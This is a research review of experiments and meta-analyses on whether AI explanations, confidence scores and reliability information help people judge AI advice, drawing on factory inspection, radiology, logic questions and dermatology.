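standardised mean difference = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people averaged 74% with explanations and 68% with advice only. The standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary, was about 12 points, so the difference was 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

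A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) calculate an interval from −0.01 to 1.02 for the meal experiment, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to very large. The interval is this wide mainly because the advice-only group was small. Pooling experiments gives more weight to the precise ones and usually narrows the interval.

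Heterogeneity means that the true effect differs from one experiment to another. Researchers often measure it with a statistic called *I*², the percentage of the variation in results that chance does not explain. When *I*² is high, the average effect may not describe any particular experiment well.

### The gain from explanations alone

Haag included only experiments in which each person had one kind of support throughout and every decision was either right or wrong. Haag also excluded experiments that used proxy tasks.

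| Advice and explanation compared with | Participants | Pooled difference | 95% interval | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Advice only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

Only the second row isolates the effect of the explanation. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, which is typical of these experiments, explanations raise accuracy by about 0.9 points. An organisation that makes 100,000 decisions would get about 900 more right.

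An effect this small is very hard to detect in a single experiment. To have an 80% chance of finding it, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group, but most of the experiments described so far had a few hundred in total. We would therefore expect conflicting results even if explanations had the same small effect everywhere.

No single study drives the estimate, which stays between 0.08 and 0.10 whichever one Haag leaves out. Removing the five most unusual results gives an estimate of 0.10 and cuts *I*² from 50% to 15%, so those five account for most of the inconsistency among the results.

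### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that its methods distorted the result. Of the 33 studies, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and 4 had a high risk. Common faults were not describing how people were assigned to groups, excluding participants after assignment and not writing an analysis plan in advance. Researchers who decide whom to exclude after seeing the data can unintentionally inflate an effect.

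| Studies comparing explanations with advice only | Pooled difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | < 0.01 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. When the high-risk studies are excluded, the estimate barely changes but is no longer significant. Its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15, so the remaining studies are compatible with little or no average benefit, and they make a large one very unlikely.

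The pattern across the risk levels gives some reason to think that even 0.09 is too high. But the pattern rests on few high-risk studies, which may also have used different tasks or explanations. Haag was also lenient, rating studies as low risk if their only fault was the lack of a published plan. In the comparison with no AI, the low-risk studies reported a larger gain than those with some concerns (0.62 versus 0.37), although that difference could be chance.

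### Feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals

Compared with advice only, feature attributions had a pooled effect of 0.11 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), example-based explanations 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactual explanations −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect of feature attributions is significant, but the other two intervals are wide enough to include an effect of the same size, so these results don't establish that attributions work better than the other types.

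But the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, and both include 0.11. The gap between attributions and counterfactuals is 0.13, with a rough interval of −0.1 to 0.4, so counterfactuals could be slightly better than attributions or much worse. Haag's test for any difference among the three types gave a *p*-value of 0.49.

The data are too imprecise to support Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, because they cannot rule out differences that would matter to a designer. The counterfactual category also includes "anchor" explanations, which state conditions under which the AI's answer would stay the same, almost the opposite of a counterfactual. The estimate of −0.02 is therefore weak evidence about the kind of explanation that helped people judge loan requests in Cau and Spano's experiment.

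### Two earlier meta-analyses

The 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues reached a similar estimate with much less data. Across 11 comparisons and 999 observations, explanations had an effect of 0.07 over advice alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The two estimates are not independent, because Haag's analysis includes some of the same experiments. The analyses also define explanations differently, since two of Schemmer's 11 comparisons tested only a confidence score, which Haag treats as part of the advice.

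Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. A designer could not predict from this evidence whether adding explanations to a new system would help or do harm. Individual results ranged from −0.55, for rules explaining predictions of reoffending, to 1.36, for similar cases explaining insulin doses. Only 15 people saw the explanations in the insulin comparison.

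People given AI advice with explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.72 on text and 0.01 on tables of data. The AI's advice may have been more useful on text, so this difference does not show that explanations work better there.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found no detectable difference from adding explanations. People with AI outperformed unaided people by an effect size of 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without them.

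This is a less direct test than Haag's because it compares different experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks or weaker AI systems, the averages could hide a real benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how to divide work between people and AI. Haag's results support that suggestion better than Vaccaro's own comparison does.

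### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Explanations had a much larger effect in two experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had 35 minutes to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, about ten seconds per board. Of the 200 boards, 28 were defective. Everyone saw an image of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. One group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected the defect was.

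In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They all saw a similar score, and one group also saw a heatmap. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages people's accuracy on faultless cases with their accuracy on faulty ones, so people can't do well just by approving everything.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
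|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Agreement rate (AI right) | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Error-recovery rate (AI wrong) | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

On Haag's scale, the gains in balanced accuracy are about 1.0 in the factory and 0.5 among the radiologists. The heatmaps did not slow either group down. In the factory, they raised both the agreement rate and the error-recovery rate, as designers hope explanations will. With heatmaps, 73% of the factory workers outperformed the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

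However, the AI's published detection rates imply that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards, so workers had few errors to catch. With the heatmap, the average worker correctly judged about 10 more of the boards that the AI got right, but only about 0.5 more of those it got wrong. Nearly all of the improvement came from workers accepting good advice that they would otherwise have rejected. Without heatmaps, they were considerably less accurate than the AI, so they had a lot to gain from relying on it more.

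The radiologists also improved by agreeing more. With the heatmap, they raised fewer false alarms but did not find more lesions. They may have become worse at catching the AI's errors, but each radiologist saw only about five such errors, so the drop could be due to chance.

Senoner and colleagues emphasise that, unlike most researchers, they tested experts on realistic work. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the factory workers and by 6.3 points when the task was repeated with online workers, so expertise probably doesn't explain why the factory result was so large.

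A better explanation is that the heatmap saved people from searching the whole board. A worker could compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component was missing. Fok and Weld think explanations should allow this kind of quick check. A radiologist who looked at the marked part of an X-ray still had to judge whether a shadow was a lesion, without an image of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison.

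The heatmap may also have worked as more detailed advice. A score indicates that a board is probably defective, and a heatmap also shows where the defect probably is. A plain box around the suspected component might have helped just as much without explaining how the AI reached its score, but the experiments did not test this.

### Whether the explanation fits the task

Haag suggests that explanations help in some experiments and not in others because they don't always fit the task. The idea comes from cognitive fit theory, which the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to explain why graphs sometimes work better than tables and sometimes worse. People solve a problem by forming a mental picture of it from the task and the information in front of them. When the information doesn't match the task, they must first translate it into a usable form, which takes effort and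 makes mistakes more likely. For example, a graph suits someone looking for a trend, but someone who needs an exact figure is better off with a table.

On this theory, an explanation's type matters less than whether its form suits the user's task. Finding a defect is a visual search, so a heatmap fits it well. A list of the image features that lowered the quality score would also be a feature attribution, but the worker would have to figure out where on the board to look. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are good evidence for this view, because a marked route reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes, while written directions with the same information did not.

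Haag also points to counterfactuals, which require people to imagine a different case. This may help someone exploring how a system behaves, but may only distract someone who has to classify cases quickly.

The theory is plausible, but Haag's data don't test it. Haag used the theory to interpret the results and did not rate how well each explanation fitted its task. Without those ratings, the theory can account for almost any result, because a success can be attributed to good fit and a failure to poor fit. A proper test would rate the fit in advance, then try each format on several tasks to see whether the best format changes with the task as predicted.

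There may also be less variation to explain than Haag implies. Without the five most unusual results, the differences between experiments are small enough to be due to chance. Fit might explain those five, but small samples or unusual designs might too.

Good fit would not necessarily protect people from errors either. An explanation that is easy to understand could make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, unless it also shows the error.

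### What the averages leave out

These meta-analyses pool accuracy, so a gain of 0.09 could come from people judging the AI's advice better or only from their agreeing with it more often. The radiologists' accuracy rose even though they probably caught no more of the AI's errors.

Most of the evidence comes from simple choices. Haag included only decisions that could be scored as right or wrong, which excludes numerical estimates such as the apartment prices in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Many of the tasks had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected wrong advice got the right answer. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one among many. Explanations that help people spot errors may therefore improve accuracy less in practice than in these experiments.

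Participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 decisions and no practice, and only 10 papers included groups who were told the right answer after each decision.

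Berger and colleagues compared people working with AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When the AI gave explanations but people got no feedback, the combination did worse (−0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but the interval from −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

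People may need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations accompany good advice. But none of the experiments randomly varied feedback, and those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. If feedback does make explanations more helpful, Haag's average would underestimate how much they help people who use a system for months and find out when it was wrong.

The meta-analyses also contain little evidence about the written rationales that LLMs produce. Haag covers only feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Unlike in their 2024 analysis, gains over unaided people were larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

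That result is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The analysis again compares different experiments, with tasks ranging from diagnosis to creative writing, and the AI systems that gave explanations may also have given better answers. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of features they examined. Experiments with an advice-only group, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, are better evidence on LLM rationales.

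## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

Haag's meta-analysis pools average accuracy, which can't show whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Testing that requires experiments that report decisions separately for right and wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 13 measured overreliance as a separate outcome and 8 measured underreliance.

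*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate discrimination ability from response bias. Discrimination ability is how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and response bias is their general tendency to accept or reject advice, whether or not it is correct. An explanation that improves discrimination can raise either the agreement rate or the error-recovery rate without lowering the other.

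People usually already follow right advice a little more often than wrong advice. In the experiment on student dropouts by Spillner and colleagues, people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. A useful explanation would widen that gap.

### An AI no more accurate than its users

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to improve people's decisions but the AI would have done better alone. In such studies, people can do better just by deferring to the AI. To avoid this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose questions for their own study on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate.

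Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working without the AI scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Each group in the main experiment had about 100 people, who learned after every answer whether they were right.

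Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was a short written argument for the LSAT and highlighting of the words behind the AI's answer for the reviews. On beer reviews, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Both groups outperformed the AI and unaided people, but explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

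Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. They conclude that explanations made people accept advice more often, whether or not it was correct. They show this pattern in a chart but report no significance test for it.

Book reviews were an exception, as people did about 5% better with an explanation when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise these errors unaided, and the feedback may have taught them to ignore the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored it, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

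The researchers also tried an adaptive design that showed evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People followed the AI's advice less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve. On each review task, the AI was still right about 18 of the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so extra scepticism could easily cause as many mistakes as it prevented.

The AI was right about 24 of the other 25, so the confidence score already separated much of the good advice from the bad. Explanations therefore had less to add than if people had seen only the AI's answer. The experiment shows that they added little to a good confidence score, which is still important for designers because most models can produce such a score.

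### Visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with visual puzzles and one with LSAT questions. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants chose the missing panel from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a rationale from an LLM or a heatmap showing which parts of the puzzle had influenced the AI.

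| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, and the explanation then raised only their confidence. Cohen and colleagues also divided 206 of the decisions by whether the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

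People who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds again, so this design could understate the effect of explanations. The second experiment avoided this problem because students answered each puzzle only once. It divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly.

Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students who saw LLM rationales agreed with the AI 84.2% of the time and recovered from its errors 16.2% of the time. Students who instead saw the AI's estimated probability for each option agreed with it 75.8% of the time and recovered from its errors 37.5% of the time. The differences in error recovery among the four AI groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

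For the probability group, the accuracy formula gives 0.6 × 0.758 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 60.5%, as reported. For the rationale group, it gives 57.0%. Students who saw rationales caught fewer than half as many errors as those who saw probabilities, but their accuracy was only 3.5 points lower because they accepted more of the right answers.

The rationales may not have caused the missed errors, because the groups also saw different advice. The answers with rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an LLM, while those with probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. The researchers also chose each group's puzzles separately to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to notice.

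### Logic questions

Explanations did much better in the LSAT experiment. Four groups of 20 students answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right.

| | Advice only | LLM rationale | Expert explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Error-recovery rate | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

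These figures also fit the formula, which gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 72.5% with rationales and 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 48.5% with advice only. Of the 24-point gain, 16 points came from students accepting right answers more often and 8 from students answering correctly more often when the AI was wrong. Designers hope explanations will have both effects, although students still got more than half of the questions wrong when the AI was wrong.

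The group with LLM rationales also scored above the AI's 60%. The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it can't show whether this group achieved complementary performance.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With 20 people and four AI errors per person, the recovery rates represent 38 correct decisions out of 80 with rationales and 22 out of 80 with advice only, all on the same four questions. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many people they needed, and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. The paper also reports identical test statistics for error recovery and accuracy, probably because of a copying mistake, so it's unclear whether the difference in error recovery is significant.

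### Why rationales may have helped only with logic

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit verbal problems, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle must translate the words back into shapes. This is the same idea as cognitive fit. They also note that the AI's probabilities were less useful on the LSAT, where ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. On the puzzles, it often spread the probabilities over several options, which could alert people to its uncertainty.

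The instructions to the models also differed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the choice it thought best. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four choices and presented its output unedited. Students could therefore compare the AI's reasons for its answer with its comments on the others, much as Miller recommends, though they also saw a recommendation. If this comparison helped them, the result supports explaining every option but gives little support for explanations that defend only one answer.

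The expert explanations may have done worse because those supporting the AI's wrong answers were deliberately written to sound reasonable. The explanations came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, who condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and then made up a supporting argument for each wrong answer in the same style.

The two tasks also used different AI models, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't isolate any one cause. Repeating the LSAT experiment with a rationale for only the AI's chosen answer would be a simple way to test how much the other three rationales mattered.

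### Separate judgements from photographs and specifications

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, two more groups of 60 people saw the AI's overall verdict on the price and its separate judgements from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of these people also saw explanations. The rates below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of decisions.

| | Overall verdict | Verdict and explanation | Verdict and separate judgements | All three |
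|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 68% | 72% | 72% | 77% |
| Error-recovery rate | 44% | 40% | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Across all four groups, explanations raised the agreement rate from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). The error-recovery rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .515). Accuracy rose by about 3 points.

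This apparent improvement with no downside is weak evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. The agreement and error-recovery rates would add up to 1 if people couldn't tell the difference. They added up to 1.10 without explanations and 1.12 with them. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was right.

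Showing the separate judgements was more clearly harmful. It raised the agreement rate from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the error-recovery rate from 41.9% to 35.8%, and both changes were significant. The effect came from cars whose photographs and specifications led the AI to the same conclusion. For those cars, the agreement rate rose from 70.8% to 80.0% and the error-recovery rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two judgements conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

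The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two judgements matched. Participants seem to have treated a match as confirmation, even though the same model had made both judgements. They received no feedback, so they couldn't discover that the AI was no more likely to be right when its judgements matched. In a real system it might well be, and people would then be sensible to take notice of a match.

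### Explanations written to persuade

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive writing should make people follow the AI more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 70% of the time. People saw the predictions either alone or with explanations that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively.

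Accuracy did not differ detectably among the four designs. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone (p = .03). Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The increase was smaller with the extreme ones, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Explanations apparently don't have to sound persuasive to make people follow advice more often.

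Marusich and colleagues then divided the decisions by whether the AI was right. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This would explain why people followed a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate themselves. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

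Longer explanations may have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Participants were more confident in an LLM's answers when its explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can make right advice seem more accurate and wrong advice seem less accurate. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of the analysis behind them. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they had citations. In another, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation. Participants rated the claims but did not have to act on them. Still, the pattern matches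 Kim and colleagues' finding that links to sources helped people reject wrong answers.

### General warnings about an AI's limitations

A system can tell users how reliable it is instead of giving reasons for an answer. Mishra and colleagues argue that people need this kind of information to override the AI in the right cases.

The simplest approach is to warn users about the AI's limitations before they start. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 members of the British public to rate their trust in an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some participants first saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

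The warning had small and inconsistent effects on trust ratings, and people did not get better at matching their trust to the AI's performance as they saw more cases. The researchers also report that this match depended far more on which set of cases people saw than on the information they received. But the AI's accuracy differed between sets, so the match would have varied in the same way even if everyone had given identical ratings. The experiment is also limited because nobody had to accept or override a diagnosis.

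### Confidence scores and performance on similar cases

People can use a confidence score to decide how much to rely on each answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence scores better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time. One AI is right 80% of the time but reports the same confidence in every answer, so someone who knows nothing else about its answers does best by following them all, which gives 80%. Another AI is right only 75% of the time. It reports high confidence in 60% of cases and is right in 95% of those, but it is right in only 45% of the rest. A person who follows its high-confidence answers and decides the rest alone would be right in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 85% of cases. That advantage over the more accurate AI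 disappears if the person also finds the remaining cases hard and gets no more than 57.5% of them right.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of information about an AI's reliability. Its 272 participants judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000, a task on which the AI was right 80% of the time. One group had no AI and another saw only its predictions. A third group also saw the AI's overall accuracy, a fourth its confidence in each prediction, and a fifth its accuracy on similar individuals.

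People scored 78.0% without AI and 79.0% with only its predictions. The score was 79.6% when they also saw the AI's overall accuracy, 81.5% when they saw its accuracy on similar cases, and 82.5% when they saw its confidence scores. The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI and slightly better than the AI alone.

The researchers had arranged for the reliability information to be misleading in four of the AI's eight errors, where the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar individuals were both high. Both were low in the other four errors. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with seeing predictions alone. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled.

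| | Overall accuracy | Confidence score | Accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1.32 | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| AI wrong, with a low score | 1.38 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| AI wrong, with a high score | 1.31 | 2.79 | 1.88 |

Every figure in the last two columns differs significantly from 1. Confidence scores and similar-case accuracy helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice that came with a low score, but also made them more likely to accept wrong advice that came with a high score. The two effects on wrong advice roughly cancelled out over all eight errors, so most of the gain in accuracy came from accepting right advice. Stating the overall accuracy could not help people distinguish one prediction from another, and there is no sign that it did.

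*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a paper on AI advice for physicians by members of the same team, says that performance on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that. People who saw this information followed confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction, and somewhat less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the latter difference was not significant.

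Reliability information therefore helps most when the AI's confidence is low on most of the answers it gets wrong. In the review tasks by Bansal and colleagues, seven of the AI's eight errors on each task were in the half of the reviews where its confidence was lowest. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5's confidence was a far weaker indicator of its errors.

People may also underuse a good score. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on the visual puzzles if a computer had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top option was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The error-recovery rate would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, but the agreement rate would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%. The students had seen the same probabilities and could have followed this rule.

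One possible reason is that people misread probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested calibrated scores, where predictions scored 80% come true about 80% of the time. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions about rain and loans closer to the AI's predictions, but decisions moved closer when the researchers also adjusted the scores to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are. By their formula, a true 80% would be shown as about 94%. They did not test whether this helped people reject wrong predictions, and Behzad and colleagues' results suggest it could make wrong predictions with high scores even harder to reject.

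When an AI is confidently wrong, its confidence won't warn users, but a rationale can if it exposes a mistake in the reasoning or helps them see a better answer. On the LSAT, where ChatGPT-5 was often sure of its mistakes, students recovered from 47.5% of them when shown rationales and 35.0% when shown probabilities. The groups are too small to establish that rationales work better for such errors, but the possibility is a good reason to test rationales and probabilities together.

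## How medical training changes the effect of explanations

Doctors can check an AI's reasons against their specialist knowledge, while the students who solved visual puzzles and logic questions had little to draw on. If an AI calls a mole cancerous because its border is irregular, a patient may be able to see the irregular border, but a dermatologist also knows how many harmless moles have one. Explanations should therefore help experts catch errors and mostly persuade everyone else that the AI is right. Medicine is a good field for testing this because researchers have run similar experiments on lay people, students, general doctors and specialists.

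### Two diagnosis tasks in dermatology

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

The lay group consisted of 623 people with no medical background. Each looked at photographs of 12 moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. The AI was right about exactly 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its answer and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw one of these:

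- a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI
- three similar images with the diagnosis the AI had given
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images

The researchers used their own model to make the diagnosis. They then sent its answer, right or wrong, to GPT-4V and told GPT-4V to explain that answer from the image.

The other group was 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Their task was much harder. They saw photographs of 12 skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses, without a list of options. On average, the AI was right in 79% of these cases.

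### Lay people followed good and bad advice more

Lay people were right about 69.7% of the moles without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much each version changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

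Compared with advice alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but the contrast between them is (p = 0.032). This pattern is consistent with explanations persuading people to follow the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

Persuasion still helped here because the AI was usually right. If these two effects stayed the same, written explanations would beat advice alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. In the study, the AI was right 83% of the time and the advantage was 2.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

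With the AI's help, people mistook fewer harmless moles for cancer but missed about as many melanomas as before. Their accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poor written explanations raised accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar images. Lay people seem to have found the written explanations convincing regardless of their quality.

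The misleading explanations were rarely made up entirely. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a lay reader had no reason to object. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V seldom invented signs of disease but often cited features that were only partly present or hard to see.

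*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article about the study, reports that LLM explanations also made people more confident in their wrong answers. The preprint's evidence for this is less direct. Average confidence rose by about 2 points both with written explanations and with advice alone. But when the AI was wrong, people's confidence matched their accuracy less well if they had read an LLM explanation, which made it a worse guide to whether they needed a second opinion.

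### The doctors had little accuracy to lose

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, advice with heatmaps by 21.6, advice with similar images by 21.0 and advice with written explanations by 17.7. The gap between advice alone and advice with written explanations could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four versions.

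Doctors may have resisted the AI's errors by relying on their own expertise, as Xu and colleagues conclude, but the task cannot show this. Lay people had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to wrong advice gave up a right answer. Doctors typed their own diagnoses and could switch from one wrong answer to another. If a doctor first typed "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease, then switched to the AI's "eczema", the doctor followed bad advice but accuracy stayed the same.

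Doctors who were right about one case in nine could not become much less accurate. A better measure would be how often they typed the same wrong diagnosis the AI had shown them.

The doctors left a lot of good advice unused. The AI was right in about four cases out of five, but even with its help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only about a third. They had the right answer somewhere in their top three about 60% of the time, so they often listed it without ranking it first. This kind of caution may protect doctors from some errors, but here it made their first diagnoses less accurate.

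Written explanations may have helped the doctors judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be useful even if the explanations don't raise accuracy, because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis might be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist. But the groups were small and this was one of many comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

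### Medical students with the same cases

The lay people and the doctors did different tasks, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of training. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students.

Participants counted as deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and experience, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (p = 0.037). It was also about 7 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

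This is the study's best evidence that training matters, but the measure doesn't separate deferring to the AI from not knowing the diagnosis. People who ignore the AI completely will still count as deferential if they can't diagnose the cases it got wrong. Each participant saw only two or three such cases, and most participants were unlikely to get them right alone. Doctors may look less deferential simply because they know more dermatology.

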